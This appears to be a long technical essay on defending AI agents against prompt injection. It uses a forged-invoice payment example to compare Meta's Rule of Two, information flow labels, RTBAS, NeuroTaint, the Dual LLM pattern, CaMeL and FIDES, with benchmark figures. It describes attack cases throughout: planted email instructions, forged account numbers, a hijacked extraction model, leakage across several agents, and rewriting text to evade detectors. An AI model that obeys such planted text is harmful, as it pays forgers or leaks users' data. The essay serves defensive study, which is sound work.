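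The rule drew praise and criticism. In *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a commentary with the same title, a security blogger welcomed the trend towards hard boundaries and Meta's plain statement that prompt injection remains unsolved. In *New prompt injection papers*, Simon Willison objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of A (reading untrusted text) and C (changing things) as safe, because an agent with both abilities could do harm even without private data. He added that making an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

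Meta's definitions resolve part of this objection. B includes sensitive systems as well as private data, so an agent that can change anything important already has B. Meta's example of an agent with only A and C is a research assistant in an isolated browser, without the user's logged-in accounts. But that assistant can fill in forms and send requests to any website, so a planted instruction could make it send spam. Meta lists spam among the problems the rule doesn't solve, along with agents' mistakes and excessive privileges. It also warns that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail because a user blindly confirms a warning. Willison's objection to the word "safe" therefore seems right, although the rule is still useful for identifying the most dangerous combinations.

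The rule is hard to apply to some jobs, such as background processes, where Meta says stopping for a person would be disruptive or ineffective. Meta is researching whether other agents could supervise instead. A supervising agent would face the same trade-off as Chrome's second model, because shielding it from planted text also makes it less able to detect a false account number.

The rule also offers little protection against false data from trusted sources. Meta's example of an agent with only B and C is an internal coding agent that filters its data by author, much as GitHub does. An invoice assistant built this way would accept mail from the printing company. If the company's clerk mistyped the account number, the assistant could pay the wrong account without breaking the Rule of Two.

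## Labelling data and blocking writes that depend on untrusted reads

A staged payment request contains an account number but not its origin, so a checker can't tell whether the number came from the supplier directory or a stranger's email. Information flow control tracks that origin. The program labels each piece of data, passes the label on to everything it computes from that data, and checks the label before a sensitive operation. To stop a forged invoice, the program needs integrity labels.

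### From keeping secrets to preventing sabotage

The first work on information flow was mostly about secrets. Denning pointed out in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) that most access controls check each access separately and ignore how information can move through a combination of permitted accesses. A program that may read a secret file and write to a public one can copy the first into the second without breaking any rule. Denning's model assigns every file, variable or user to a security class and specifies which classes information may flow between. Information flows from one object to another whenever the first affects the value of the second, so the model covers influence as well as copying.

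The Biba model, from 1977, uses similar rules to prevent sabotage. Some data is harmless to reveal but dangerous to change. For instance, a database of transport routes might be used by many unimportant programs and by one that plans military supplies in an emergency. Everyone may read it, but hardly anyone should be able to alter it. A single security level can't express both rules, so the model gives programs and data a separate integrity level. A supplier directory needs the same treatment because many employees may look things up in it and every payment depends on it.

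In the best-known version of the Biba model, the levels are fixed. A program can't read data below its own level or modify data above it. A second version, the low-water mark policy, lets a program read anything but lowers its level to that of the least trustworthy data it has read:

new level of program = min(old level of program, level of data read)

The program can then modify only data at or below its new level. This prevents low-integrity data from influencing high-integrity data through any chain of programs. But the rule is awkward to use, because one careless read can stop a program from changing the data it was supposed to change, and the only way to recover is to restart the program.

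### Two labels and a join

The simplest scheme for an agent has two labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted. The symbol ⊑ means "may flow to", and the one rule is T ⊑ U. Trusted data may go anywhere, but untrusted data may not go where the program requires trusted data. When the program combines two pieces of data, the result takes their join, written ⊔:

T ⊔ T = T
T ⊔ U = U
U ⊔ U = U

The join is the least restrictive label that both inputs may flow to. Denning explains why it can't be less restrictive than either input. If a program could store a + b somewhere it couldn't store a, it could set b to zero and store the sum, which equals a. She shows that, under a few natural assumptions, the classes form a lattice, which is an ordered set where any two elements have a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. The Biba model takes a minimum instead of an upper bound only because it puts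 the most trusted level at the top.

A label can also list everyone who could have written the data. Costa and colleagues describe this version, in which the join is the union of the lists. If Ana, Ben and Cara could have written one document and Ben, Cara and Dev another, any of the four could have influenced a text based on both:

{Ana, Ben, Cara} ⊔ {Ben, Cara, Dev} = {Ana, Ben, Cara, Dev}

The directory entry for the printing company might have the label {finance team}, and the email might have the label {anyone with the address}. A payment based on both would have both labels. The company making the payment could then require that everyone on a payment's labels belong to the finance team, which is more flexible than only dividing data into trusted and untrusted.

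Secrecy labels, by contrast, list who may read the data, and their join is the intersection of those lists, because only someone allowed to read both sources should read the combination. A system can keep both kinds of label on the same data. For example, a payroll file is trusted but secret, while a public web page is neither trusted nor secret.

An integrity label doesn't indicate whether the data is correct. If the finance team enters an account number wrongly, the number is still trusted.

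### The tracking loop

Costa and colleagues add labels to the agent loop as follows.

1. The program labels the system message and the user's request as trusted.
2. It labels the conversation history with the join of all the messages in it.
3. When the model proposes a tool call, the choice of tool and every argument take the label of the history.
4. If the call is consequential, the program runs it only if the choice of tool and all the arguments are trusted. Otherwise it stops.
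5. The tool's result takes the join of the call, its arguments and all the data the tool may have read. The program adds the result to the history and returns to step 2.

Write ℓ_f for the label on the choice of tool f and ℓ₁ to ℓₙ for the labels on its arguments. The check in step 4 is then

ℓ_f ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ = T

Step 3 deliberately assumes that the whole history influenced the model's output, because a program can't tell which parts did. The output also takes the label of the tool descriptions, which Costa and colleagues assume are trusted. This assumption is risky for tools from an unknown server, because text planted in a description would be labelled trusted. Labelling those descriptions untrusted would be safer, but the agent could then make no consequential calls at all.

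The developer decides which calls are consequential. In the invoice example, send_money and update_supplier_record clearly are. The table follows the labels through the run.

| Event | Label of the call | Label of the new message | Label of the history afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks the assistant to pay the invoice | – | T | T |
| The assistant calls read_email | T | U | U |
| The assistant calls lookup_supplier | U, but allowed because it is a read | U | U |
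| The assistant calls send_money | U, so blocked | – | U |

In the third row, the directory's result is untrusted even though the directory itself is trusted. The assistant had already read the email when it chose which supplier to look up, and a forged email could have led it to look up the wrong one. The program therefore blocks the payment even if the assistant uses the directory's account number.

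Doing the lookup first doesn't help. The directory entry would then be trusted, but the history would become untrusted as soon as the assistant opened the email, and so would every argument the model produced afterwards. The program would allow a payment only before the assistant opened the email, when the assistant wouldn't yet know the amount.

This protects much better than looking for suspicious text. The program stops the forged invoice whether the email contains a hidden command or just a false account number, and whether or not it deceives the model. It also stops the email from changing the supplier directory, which would have undermined several earlier defences. But it blocks the genuine invoice for the same reason, and plain tracking prevents agents from completing many ordinary tasks.

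### Why one untrusted read is enough

The program only ever adds messages to the history, and a join can't be less restrictive than its inputs. If h is the history's label and m is the label of a new message, then

h ⊑ h ⊔ m

Once h is U, it stays U whatever the assistant reads next. Suppose a user asks the assistant to summarise a newsletter and later, in the same conversation, to pay the rent. The program blocks the payment even though the newsletter has nothing to do with the rent. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls this spread of labels to unrelated actions "label creep", a familiar problem in information flow control.

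Ordinary programs can limit how far an untrusted label spreads. Denning describes Fenton's Data Mark Machine, which keeps a label for the program's current position. The machine raises this label when the program enters a branch that depends on untrusted data, and restores the old label when the program leaves the branch, since the code after it runs either way. An agent's history has no comparable point after which an untrusted email can no longer influence the model, because the model receives the whole history on every turn. Starting a new conversation resets the label, but a summary carried over from the old one would also be untrusted.

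Some systems keep only one label for a whole session. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) describes SAMOS, a gateway that every call to an MCP server passes through. Developers or administrators annotate each tool by hand to show whether the data it reads and writes has high or low confidentiality, and each call updates the session's label. In a case study, an agent reads a planted issue in a public GitHub repository and then tries to open a private repository. SAMOS blocks this because the session already has a public label.

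This design is easier to add to existing tools than labels on individual pieces of data, but it is harder to apply when one tool reads both public and private data. GitHub's file-reading tool can open both kinds of repository, so it would have to report which kind it had read, or the developer would have to split it in two. The thesis tests SAMOS only on this attack and doesn't measure how many legitimate tasks it blocks. SAMOS also tracks only confidentiality, so it wouldn't detect the forged invoice, because that requires tracking who wrote the email.

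### Noninterference and explicit secrecy

The strongest property a system of this kind can have is noninterference. For integrity, it means that changing the untrusted inputs changes nothing in the trusted outputs. Write d₁ =ᴛ d₂ if two states of the company's data agree on every trusted item, and R(d) for the state after the agent has run on d. Noninterference requires that

if d₁ =ᴛ d₂, then R(d₁) =ᴛ R(d₂)

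In the invoice example, the bank account and the supplier directory must end up the same whether the assistant reads the genuine email or the forgery.

Costa and colleagues settle for a weaker property called explicit secrecy. They define it for confidential data, but it has an integrity version. Take the path the agent followed in one run and treat its effect on the data as a function g. The requirement is then

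if d₁ =ᴛ d₂, then g(d₁) =ᴛ g(d₂)

Unlike noninterference, the weaker property uses the same path on both sides. It rules out copying an untrusted value into a trusted record, but ignores any influence untrusted data has on which path the agent takes. Suppose the user has fixed the amount and account for a rent payment, but an email determines whether the assistant pays. The weaker property holds because no value from the email enters the payment, but noninterference fails because the assistant pays in one run and not in the other.

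Costa and colleagues consider full noninterference too restrictive. For confidentiality, it would in effect forbid any call that may write public data after any call that may read secret data. By the same reasoning, for integrity it would forbid any call that may write trusted data after any call that may read untrusted data.

Suppose the agent reads an untrusted email and then proposes a write to a trusted record. Under noninterference, that record must end up the same whatever the email contained. The model's proposal depends on a history that includes the email, and the program has no way to prove that a different email would have led to the same proposal. Nor does it know what the model would have proposed instead. The only outcome it can guarantee for every possible email is that the write doesn't happen. This gives the rule:

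After any call that may read untrusted data, make no call that may write trusted data.

This is strict read-write separation. A payment could still go ahead after the agent reads the email if all its details were settled beforehand and nothing in the email could cancel it. The invoice payment can't go ahead because its amount is in the email.

The tracking loop enforces the same rule within a single conversation, as long as every tool that can change trusted data counts as consequential. After the assistant reads the email, the program refuses all calls to these tools, whatever the email contained. The loop provides more than explicit secrecy for these writes because it checks the label on the decision to make a call as well as the labels on the arguments. Costa and colleagues' rule for confidential data checks only the information being sent, so someone who can observe which tools the agent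 calls might still learn something from the sequence.

Noninterference can be formally proved for more flexible agents too. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, proved a version of it for every program in a small language they designed for agents, and checked the proof by computer. Their version compares probabilities, since a model can respond differently to the same input, and ignores what an observer could learn from whether a run finishes. The proof shows that the language tracks labels correctly, but it doesn't make the invoice easier to pay, because a payment that depends on the email is still untrusted.

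### Influence from a step that never ran

Denning calls direct copying an explicit flow. An implicit flow occurs when data determines which step a program takes, and it can occur even when the program skips the step. Her example, with a starting value for b added, is:

b := 1
if a = 0 then b := 0

If a is 0, the program changes b from 1 to 0, and a tracker can pass a's label on to b. Otherwise, the program skips the assignment, and a tracker that updates labels only when assignments run leaves b's label unchanged. But b depends on a in this case too, because anyone who sees that b is still 1 knows that a wasn't 0.

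The same thing could happen in a payment program:

pay := yes
if the email contains "withdrawn" then pay := no
if pay = yes then send the payment

Suppose the variable `pay` starts as "yes" and is trusted. If the email contains the word, `pay` becomes untrusted and no payment follows. If it doesn't, `pay` is still "yes" and trusted, so the program sends the payment. The email determined the outcome, but the tracker found nothing untrusted, so a forger could cause the payment by leaving the word out.

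Fenton's label on the program's position doesn't solve this if variables can change their labels, because the machine doesn't run the skipped branch and so has no assignment there to label. Denning's condition solves it by requiring the test's label to pass to everything that any branch could change, including branches that don't run. A program can apply this condition by examining the code beforehand and marking pay as untrusted whether or not the email contains the word.

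Another solution is to fix each variable's label in advance and refuse assignments that break the rules. Denning reports that Fenton proved this sufficient. In the example, pay would always be labelled trusted, so the program would refuse to let an email change it to "no". The email would then have no influence, but the assistant would pay the invoice even if the supplier had really withdrawn it.

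Neither solution works inside a language model, because nobody can list the branches the model didn't take. The tracking loop avoids the problem by treating the model's whole output as dependent on its whole input. The problem returns when a system tracks values through program code to label them more finely. Garby and colleagues found it in CaMeL, a system in which a model writes a program for each task. It occurs there because CaMeL's tracker raises a variable's label only on the branch that runs.

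### Masking what seems irrelevant

If an agent's next action depends on only a few of the messages in its history, a system could label the action according to those alone. In the rent example, it would have to detect that the action doesn't depend on the newsletter. Zhong and colleagues' system, RTBAS, uses a component called a screener to estimate which messages the action depends on.

Before each output, the screener picks the parts of the history that seem relevant. The program joins their labels and hides from the model everything with a label more restrictive than the result. If the screener picks only trusted parts, the model receives no untrusted text and its next call is trusted. If the screener picks an untrusted part, the model receives the untrusted text too, and the program asks the user before any call that the policy doesn't allow.

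Zhong and colleagues tested two screeners. One is a second language model that receives the history in numbered parts and chooses the relevant ones. The other uses attention scores, which estimate how strongly each piece of the input influences the output. For this screener, the agent's model, GPT-4o, first produces a draft. Because GPT-4o's internal workings aren't public, a small open-weight model, Phi-3-Mini, computes the scores for that draft. A simple neural network then uses the scores to classify each part of the history. The network reached 81% accuracy on test data after training on examples from 40 AgentDojo cases.

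An accuracy of 81% is acceptable because of the masking, but it would be alarming if the screener only decided which labels to apply. If the screener wrongly leaves out the email, the model doesn't receive it, so the call is independent of its text. If the screener wrongly includes the email, the program asks for an unnecessary confirmation. Mistakes can therefore leave tasks unfinished and waste the user's time, but they don't let planted text produce a payment that the program treats as trusted. The screener does process the email, so planted text could still make it flag an unrelated payment and delay it.

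On AgentDojo, RTBAS stopped every attack that broke its policy. The program skipped suspicious calls in this test instead of asking anyone. Without an attack, the agent's utility fell by 10% with the language-model screener and 7.4% with attention scores. The loss was far larger in the Slack tasks, where utility was 22% and 33% respectively. Many of those tasks require acting on a website's contents, so the untrusted text was relevant and masking couldn't help. In the banking tasks, screening roughly doubled the running time and cost.

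The results also depend on the initial labels. In one workspace task, possible attack text appeared in something the user had written, so RTBAS treated it as trusted and didn't track it. Unlabelled parts of the history also count as trusted and public by default, which is risky for a tool nobody has reviewed. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an email's sender field could count as trusted because it has a strict format, but a valid format doesn't prove who sent the message.

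A separate test of 37 shopping, payment and flight-booking tasks measured errors in handling private data. The paper appears to swap the definitions of its two error rates, but the results for the simple baselines make clear which rate is which.

| Method | Asked for confirmation unnecessarily | Failed to ask when it should have |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before every call | 29.7% | 0% |
| Hide all private data and never ask | 0% | 51.4% |
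| RTBAS with a language-model screener | 8.1% | 10.8% |
| RTBAS with attention scores | 16.2% | 10.8% |

A failure to ask doesn't necessarily mean a leak. The method that hides everything fails to ask most often, although its model never receives private data. For example, it goes ahead without the credit card number when it should have asked whether to use it.

The screeners were less accurate at identifying exactly which kinds of private data a call used. The language model was right for 70.0% of calls and the attention scores for 57.3%. The attention scores were only slightly more accurate than assuming that every call used all the available private data, which was right for 56.7%.

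### Reconstructing influence afterwards

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, a system that uses estimates for auditing. It examines the log of a completed run and reports which untrusted sources influenced which sensitive calls. It doesn't block anything, so in the invoice example it would produce its report after the assistant had made the payment.

NeuroTaint builds a graph of how data moved between tools, the agent's memory and later sessions. For each sensitive call, it then looks for traces of the untrusted text in the arguments, starting with the cheapest test:

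- It adds a unique random marker to tool results where it can and checks whether the marker reappears.
- It looks for overlapping text.
- It compares meanings by turning both texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and measuring how similar these are.
- It splits long sources into pieces and compares each piece separately, in case the relevant sentence is buried in a long page.

If none of these finds a match, NeuroTaint tests whether the untrusted source influenced the decision itself. It replaces the source with a neutral placeholder, such as a message that no information was found, and uses a language model to judge whether the agent would still have made the same call. The model also outputs its confidence, which Cai and colleagues caution is not a calibrated probability.

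The researchers tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, a benchmark they built with 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. In 200 of the scenarios, untrusted data was meant to influence a sensitive call. NeuroTaint detected 187 of these and raised 16 false alarms in the other 200. The table groups the 200 scenarios with intended influence by the evidence needed to detect it.

| Evidence | Scenarios | Detected |
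|---|---|---|
| The marker reappears | 15 | 15 |
| Some of the text reappears | 45 | 45 |
| One piece of a long source reappears | 15 | 15 |
| The meaning reappears in other words | 85 | 75 |
| The source changed the agent's decision | 40 | 37 |

Most of the misses came from repeated paraphrasing. The false alarms were mostly calls that were on the same topic as the source, or whose content the model could have known without it. In a further test, Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the flagged cases and removed all 16 false alarms, but it also dismissed 8 of the 187 correct detections.

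A baseline based on Costa and colleagues' system did much worse, with 92 misses and 106 false alarms. This is poor evidence against their tracking rule, because the baseline flagged nothing in four of the 20 frameworks, which suggests that it didn't work properly there. The rule treats everything after the first untrusted read as influenced, so it can't miss an influence within a single conversation if the source has the right label, but it would raise many false alarms.

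NeuroTaint's main results come from agents running GPT-4.1-mini. On agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6, it detected only 52.1% of the intended influences. Some of this drop occurred because stronger models often refused to act on the untrusted text, which left less influence to detect. The figures don't separate these refusals from influences that NeuroTaint missed.

The forged invoice would be easy to detect if the assistant copied the account number from the email. The published formula for text overlap may even be too sensitive for such short values. With the threshold used in the tests, an email could match an eight-digit account number by containing just two of its digits in the right order. A genuine invoice would also correctly match, because it influenced the payment. If the invoice and the directory gave the same number, the match wouldn't show which one the assistant had used.

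### A rule against an error rate

NeuroTaint missed 6.5% of the influences in its main test. That may be acceptable for an audit, where the alternative is often no record. If the company used the same estimate to decide which payments to allow, each miss could let through a payment to a forger.

The miss rate would not stay at 6.5% either. It describes only the texts in the test, whereas the tracking rule holds for every email an attacker could write, provided the labels are right. An attacker can rewrite a message until its similarity score falls below the threshold, and can practise on their own copy of NeuroTaint because its code is public. The language model that judges influence also has to process text that the attacker may have written.

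RTBAS uses its estimate more safely, because the program enforces the screener's output. This makes it promising for the newsletter and the rent. It does little for the invoice, where the email is relevant. If the screener marks the email as relevant, the payment is untrusted and the program has to ask the user. If not, the program hides the email and the assistant can no longer see that the bill is for 1,240 pounds.

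## Hiding read results from the planner

In the tracking loop, the assistant loses the ability to pay as soon as the program adds the email to the conversation history, because everything the model outputs afterwards counts as untrusted. The program can keep the planner's history trusted by storing the email under a name, such as $VAR1, and giving the planner only the name. The planner can still put $VAR1 into a tool call as an argument, but the email's contents can't influence which tool it calls.

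### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the assistant's work between two language models. The privileged model receives the user's request and chooses the tool calls, so it is the planner. The quarantined model processes untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, runs the tools and stores their results. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the steps are:

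1. The privileged model requests the latest email, and the controller saves it as $VAR1.
2. The privileged model requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller inserts the email's text into that request and sends it to the quarantined model.
3. The controller saves the summary as $VAR2 and tells the privileged model only that the summary is ready.
4. The privileged model outputs a sentence containing the name $VAR2, and the controller fills in the summary on the user's screen.

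The summary must also stay hidden, because an instruction planted in the email could reappear in it. Willison allows one exception, for answers from a fixed list of categories, which the controller can check before passing on.

He also called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. It also doesn't stop the user from following an instruction in the summary to paste private data into an attacker's website.

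Researchers at Google DeepMind later found another weakness. In their example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and both Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The planner correctly decides to find the notes, extract the two details, fetch the document and send it. But text planted in the notes can make the quarantined model, which extracts the details, return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The assistant then makes the calls the planner chose, but sends the document to the attacker. An assistant that took the account number from a forged invoice would fail in the same way.

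### CaMeL's program for the invoice

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, keeps the two models and adds a check on the values that pass between tools. Willison, who proposed the dual-model pattern, welcomed CaMeL as the first defence he had seen that claimed strong guarantees (*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, 2025).

CaMeL's planner receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted version of Python. A custom interpreter then runs the program. For the invoice, the program might be:

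```
email = read_email("this morning's printing invoice")
invoice = query_quarantined_llm(
    "Extract the amount due and the account number", email,
    output_schema=Invoice)
supplier = lookup_supplier("printing supplier")
send_money(account=supplier.account, amount=invoice.amount)
```

The planner writes this before any tool runs. In the second step, the quarantined model processes the email and must return an amount and an account number in a set format. The planner never receives either value.

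The interpreter tags every value with its source and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their tags.

| Value | Sources on its tag |
|---|---|
| "printing supplier" | The user's request |
| email | The outside sender |
| invoice.amount | The outside sender and the quarantined model |
| supplier.account | The supplier directory and the user's request |

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that examines the call, its arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call. The company could allow send_money if the account number comes from the directory and the amount is at most 1,500 pounds. The program above would satisfy this policy, so the assistant would pay the invoice.

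Plain tracking blocked this payment because the email might have influenced which supplier the model looked up. In CaMeL, the supplier's name comes from the user's request and the email can't change it, so the directory's account number stays trusted. If the planner had written account=invoice.account instead, the policy would deny the payment or ask the user to approve it.

The planner could also include a step for the case where the two account numbers differ:

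```
if invoice.account != supplier.account:
    ask_user("The account numbers differ", invoice, supplier)
else:
    send_money(account=supplier.account, amount=invoice.amount)
```

The email now determines which branch runs, but it can't add a new one. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes this as CaMeL's main guarantee about control flow. A forged email could trigger the question to the user, or avoid it by leaving out the account number, but it couldn't make the assistant edit the supplier directory, because the program contains no call to update_supplier_record.

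Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. CaMeL's developers acknowledge this burden, and Willison worries about any design that expects ordinary users to think about security policies, which he finds hard even after two decades working on application security. But he sees an unexpected benefit for privacy. Extracting an amount from an email is easier than writing the plan, so a small model on the user's own computer could do it, and the company that hosts the more capable planner would never receive the email.

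### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

CaMeL's developers claimed that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo. Peters-Gill and colleagues summarise the published tests as showing that CaMeL was much more secure than filtering the tools or marking untrusted text, with a comparatively modest loss of utility. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) compares the results of its own system, TACIT, with CaMeL's published scores for the same models and finds similar utility.

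Later reruns of CaMeL support the security claim but show a much larger loss of utility. *Kairos* (2026) and *SecureClaw* (2026) each present a competing defence and compare it with CaMeL. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, ran CaMeL without attacks because they were building an extension to it. The first two rows of the table are averages over AgentDojo's four settings.

| Rerun of CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
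|---|---|---|
| *Kairos*, one agent model | 0.2% | 38.0% |
| *Kairos*, another agent model | 0.4% | 40.4% |
| *SecureClaw* | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 (29.9%) |
| Nikolaou and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Not tested | 49 of 97 (50.5%) |

Progent, which checks each call against a list of rules but lets the planner read everything, completed about twice as many tasks in both comparisons. In the *Kairos* tests, it completed 78.2% and 82.1% of tasks, but 11.5% and 5.4% of attacks succeeded. Both attack success rates are well above the 1.0% that Progent's developers reported, which is a reason to be cautious about any defence's results from a single group.

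*SecureClaw* presents a competing system, so its developers had little reason to tune CaMeL carefully, and they had to adapt the published code to their test setup. Nikolaou and colleagues didn't have this conflict of interest, and CaMeL still completed only about half the tasks in their run. Their results also separate tasks where the policy blocked the plan from tasks where the policy allowed the plan but it didn't do what the user wanted. The table combines their counts to give CaMeL's results alone.

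| Setting | Completed | Blocked by a policy | Allowed, but didn't do the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 28 of 40 | 7 | 5 |
| Travel | 9 of 20 | 1 | 10 |
| Banking | 6 of 16 | 8 | 2 |
| Slack | 6 of 21 | 10 | 5 |

A better planner would probably help most in travel, where only one plan broke a policy, and less in banking, where policies blocked half the tasks. An assistant's work paying invoices is more like the banking tasks.

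Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on a version of AgentDojo in which several agents share the work. They set no policies, so their results show only how much worse the planner does when it can't see the data. They found that this loss tends to shrink as models become more capable and is modest for the strongest ones. But even a stronger model can't complete a task if every workable plan breaks a policy. The planner also has to write code for results it will never see, so it can't write invoice.amount unless it already knows that the result will have a field with that name.

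### FIDES hides only what would change the label

CaMeL's planner can't change its program in response to what a lookup returns, even when the source is trusted. Suppose the supplier directory lists two accounts for the printing company, one for pounds and one for euros. A person would read the entry and choose the account in pounds, but CaMeL's planner would have to plan for this possibility before the lookup.

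FIDES, the planner that Costa and colleagues built on their tracking loop, works one call at a time and hides less. When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares the label on each part with the label on the conversation history. If ℓ is the label on a value and h is the history's label, the program replaces the value with a variable name whenever

ℓ ⋢ h

The program hides a value from the planner only if adding it would make the history less trusted. While the history is trusted, the planner receives directory entries in full but gets only names that stand for the subject and body of an outsider's email. If the history is already untrusted, hiding another untrusted value would have no benefit, so the program shows it.

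The planner has two ways to use a hidden value that it can't simply pass on. It can send a question about the value to a quarantined model, which puts its answer in a new variable. Or it can inspect the value directly, which adds the text to the history and makes the history untrusted. For the invoice, a run could go like this:

1. The planner calls read_email and receives the name #email.body.
2. It asks the quarantined model for the amount due in #email.body. The answer goes into #amount.
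3. It calls lookup_supplier and receives the directory entry, including the account number.
4. It calls send_money with that account number and #amount. The program replaces #amount with 1,240 just before making the payment.

The planner chose the tool and the account from trusted information, so both are trusted. Only the amount is untrusted, so the labelled call is

send_money^T(account^T, amount^U)

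In the plain tracking loop, every part of this call would have been untrusted. Separate labels let the company set a different rule for each argument. Costa and colleagues give the example of a tool that sends a message. The choice of tool and the recipient have to be trusted, but the body may contain untrusted text, such as the results of a web search. The company could similarly require a trusted account number for payments but accept an amount from the email, perhaps up to a limit.

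### How FIDES performed

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, mainly with GPT-4o, and averaged the results over five runs. They compared it with a basic planner that receives every result in full. They ran each with and without the policy checks, which block calls with the wrong labels.

Without the checks, 152 injections succeeded against the basic planner, 21 against FIDES, and 20 against AgentDojo's tool filter. FIDES allowed some attacks because its planner could inspect an untrusted value and then follow the instructions in it. With the checks on, no injections succeeded against any planner. The checks therefore account for the drop from 152 to zero, and hiding results mainly helps planners complete more tasks while the checks are on.

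These counts come after a manual review. AgentDojo's scoring recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with checks, but Costa and colleagues judged that none was a real injection. One attack, for example, tried to get the agent to invite an outsider to the Slack workspace. AgentDojo counted the agent's tool call as a success, although the policy had blocked the invitation.

The next table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

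| Planner | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| GPT-4o, basic, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o, FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |
| o1, basic, no checks | 70.0% | 82.0% | 96.2% | 87.6% |
| o1, basic, with checks | 48.0% | 75.0% | 37.5% | 17.1% |
| o1, FIDES, with checks | 64.5% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 54.3% |

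Plain tracking greatly reduced task completion in banking and Slack, and FIDES recovered part of the loss. Averaged over the four settings, FIDES with checks completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic planner with checks when both used GPT-4o, and 16 points more with o1.

Travel was the exception. Many travel tasks use tools that the policies allowed even after the agent had read untrusted text, provided no private data leaked, so the basic planner could read hotel reviews and continue normally. FIDES hid the reviews in variables, which GPT-4o often handled badly, for instance by confusing their names. With o1, the gap between the planners shrank from 32 points to 7.

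Costa and colleagues call the overall loss of utility modest, and report that with the policy checks off, FIDES with o1 did only 6.3% worse than the basic planner. With the checks on, it completed an average of about 61% of tasks, compared with 84% for the basic planner without them. In banking, it completed 56.2% instead of 96.2%. The checks stop far more tasks than the difficulty of handling variables does. Many of the blocked banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the checks are meant to prevent.

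The results also depend on labels that suited the benchmark. The researchers marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A company would not have a list of the types of data that attackers will use.

One way to complete more tasks is to give the planner the policies. FIDES's planner can break a policy by accident because it isn't given the policy. In one Slack task, GPT-4o listed the available channels even though the user had already named the right one, and this read lowered the trust label. *APPA* (2026) describes a later planner, Prudentia, that builds on FIDES and gives the model both the labels and the policies. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) proposes judging such planners mainly by the share of tasks they complete with at most k requests for human approval. For an assistant that handles 2,080 invoices a year, this measure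 would be more informative than a completion rate alone, because an agent can complete almost any task if it can ask for approval at every step.

### The right call with the wrong value

A value hidden from the planner can still be wrong when it reaches a tool. Suppose a user asks the assistant to summarize three emails and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. One email contains an instruction to leave the summary empty, and the quarantined model follows it. The policy allows the message because the planner chose the right tool and recipient, so the colleague receives an empty summary. Costa and colleagues note that a stricter policy could also require the message body to be trusted. But then the assistant could never send a summary of an outsider's email.

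The payment policy in the FIDES evaluation was looser than the invoice example requires. For send_money, it checked only the label on the decision to make the call, not the labels on the arguments. If the planner had passed the account number from a forged invoice as a variable, the policy would have allowed the payment, so the result of zero successful injections doesn't cover this kind of forgery. FIDES records the labels on the arguments and can enforce a rule that checks them, but the company has to write that rule.

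Some attacks target only the text that the user reads. One AgentDojo attack makes the assistant call a particular place gorgeous and recommend a visit. Costa and colleagues didn't count such cases as injections because they changed no tool calls and leaked no private data. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* describes a similar case where TACIT's agent booked the hotel the user wanted but quoted reviews that recommended another one. AgentDojo counted this as a successful attack because the other hotel's name appeared in the answer. Excluding these cases is fair in a test of whether planted text can control tools. But a user who acts on the recommendation may still be harmed, so Costa and colleagues suggest that the screen could mark such text as untrusted.

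The planner can still learn from messages whose contents are hidden, for example by counting them. In one published run, the user asked FIDES's simple variant, which can't inspect values, to add Alice to the Slack channel with the fewest messages. The planner received only variable names in place of the channels' names and messages, but it chose the right channel by counting the variables. Anyone able to post in those channels could have influenced the choice by changing the count. Labeling the number of messages as untrusted too would prevent this, but then the planner couldn't have completed the task.

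A planner that lacks information may guess. In a banking task, the user wanted the password changed if there was a suspicious transaction. The planner couldn't see the transaction's description, so it judged the transaction suspicious because the amount was large, and changed the password without checking further. AgentDojo counted the task as completed, and the planner broke no policy. In other tasks, the simple variant guessed which hotel had the best reviews without receiving any reviews. Some of the completed tasks in these evaluations are therefore lucky guesses, which would be worrying in an assistant that handles payments.

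The separation can also fail when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL with GPT-5.2. The user asked it to summarise some job applications and send the summary to Julie on Slack. One agent fetched the applications from a database, a second coordinated the work and had them summarised, and a third sent messages. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database to send the data to an outside email address. The first two agents' plans were unaffected because their planners never received the instruction. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its written request to the third agent, which treated the request as coming from its user, and the third agent's planner added an email to the attacker.

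Their solution sends instructions and data between agents separately, so the receiving planner still gets only names for the data. On their benchmark, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran it independently, and none when the agents also sent instructions and data separately. The last improvement is small on average, but the three-agent example shows that CaMeL's guarantee for one agent doesn't extend to a group.

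### Checking the plan before it runs

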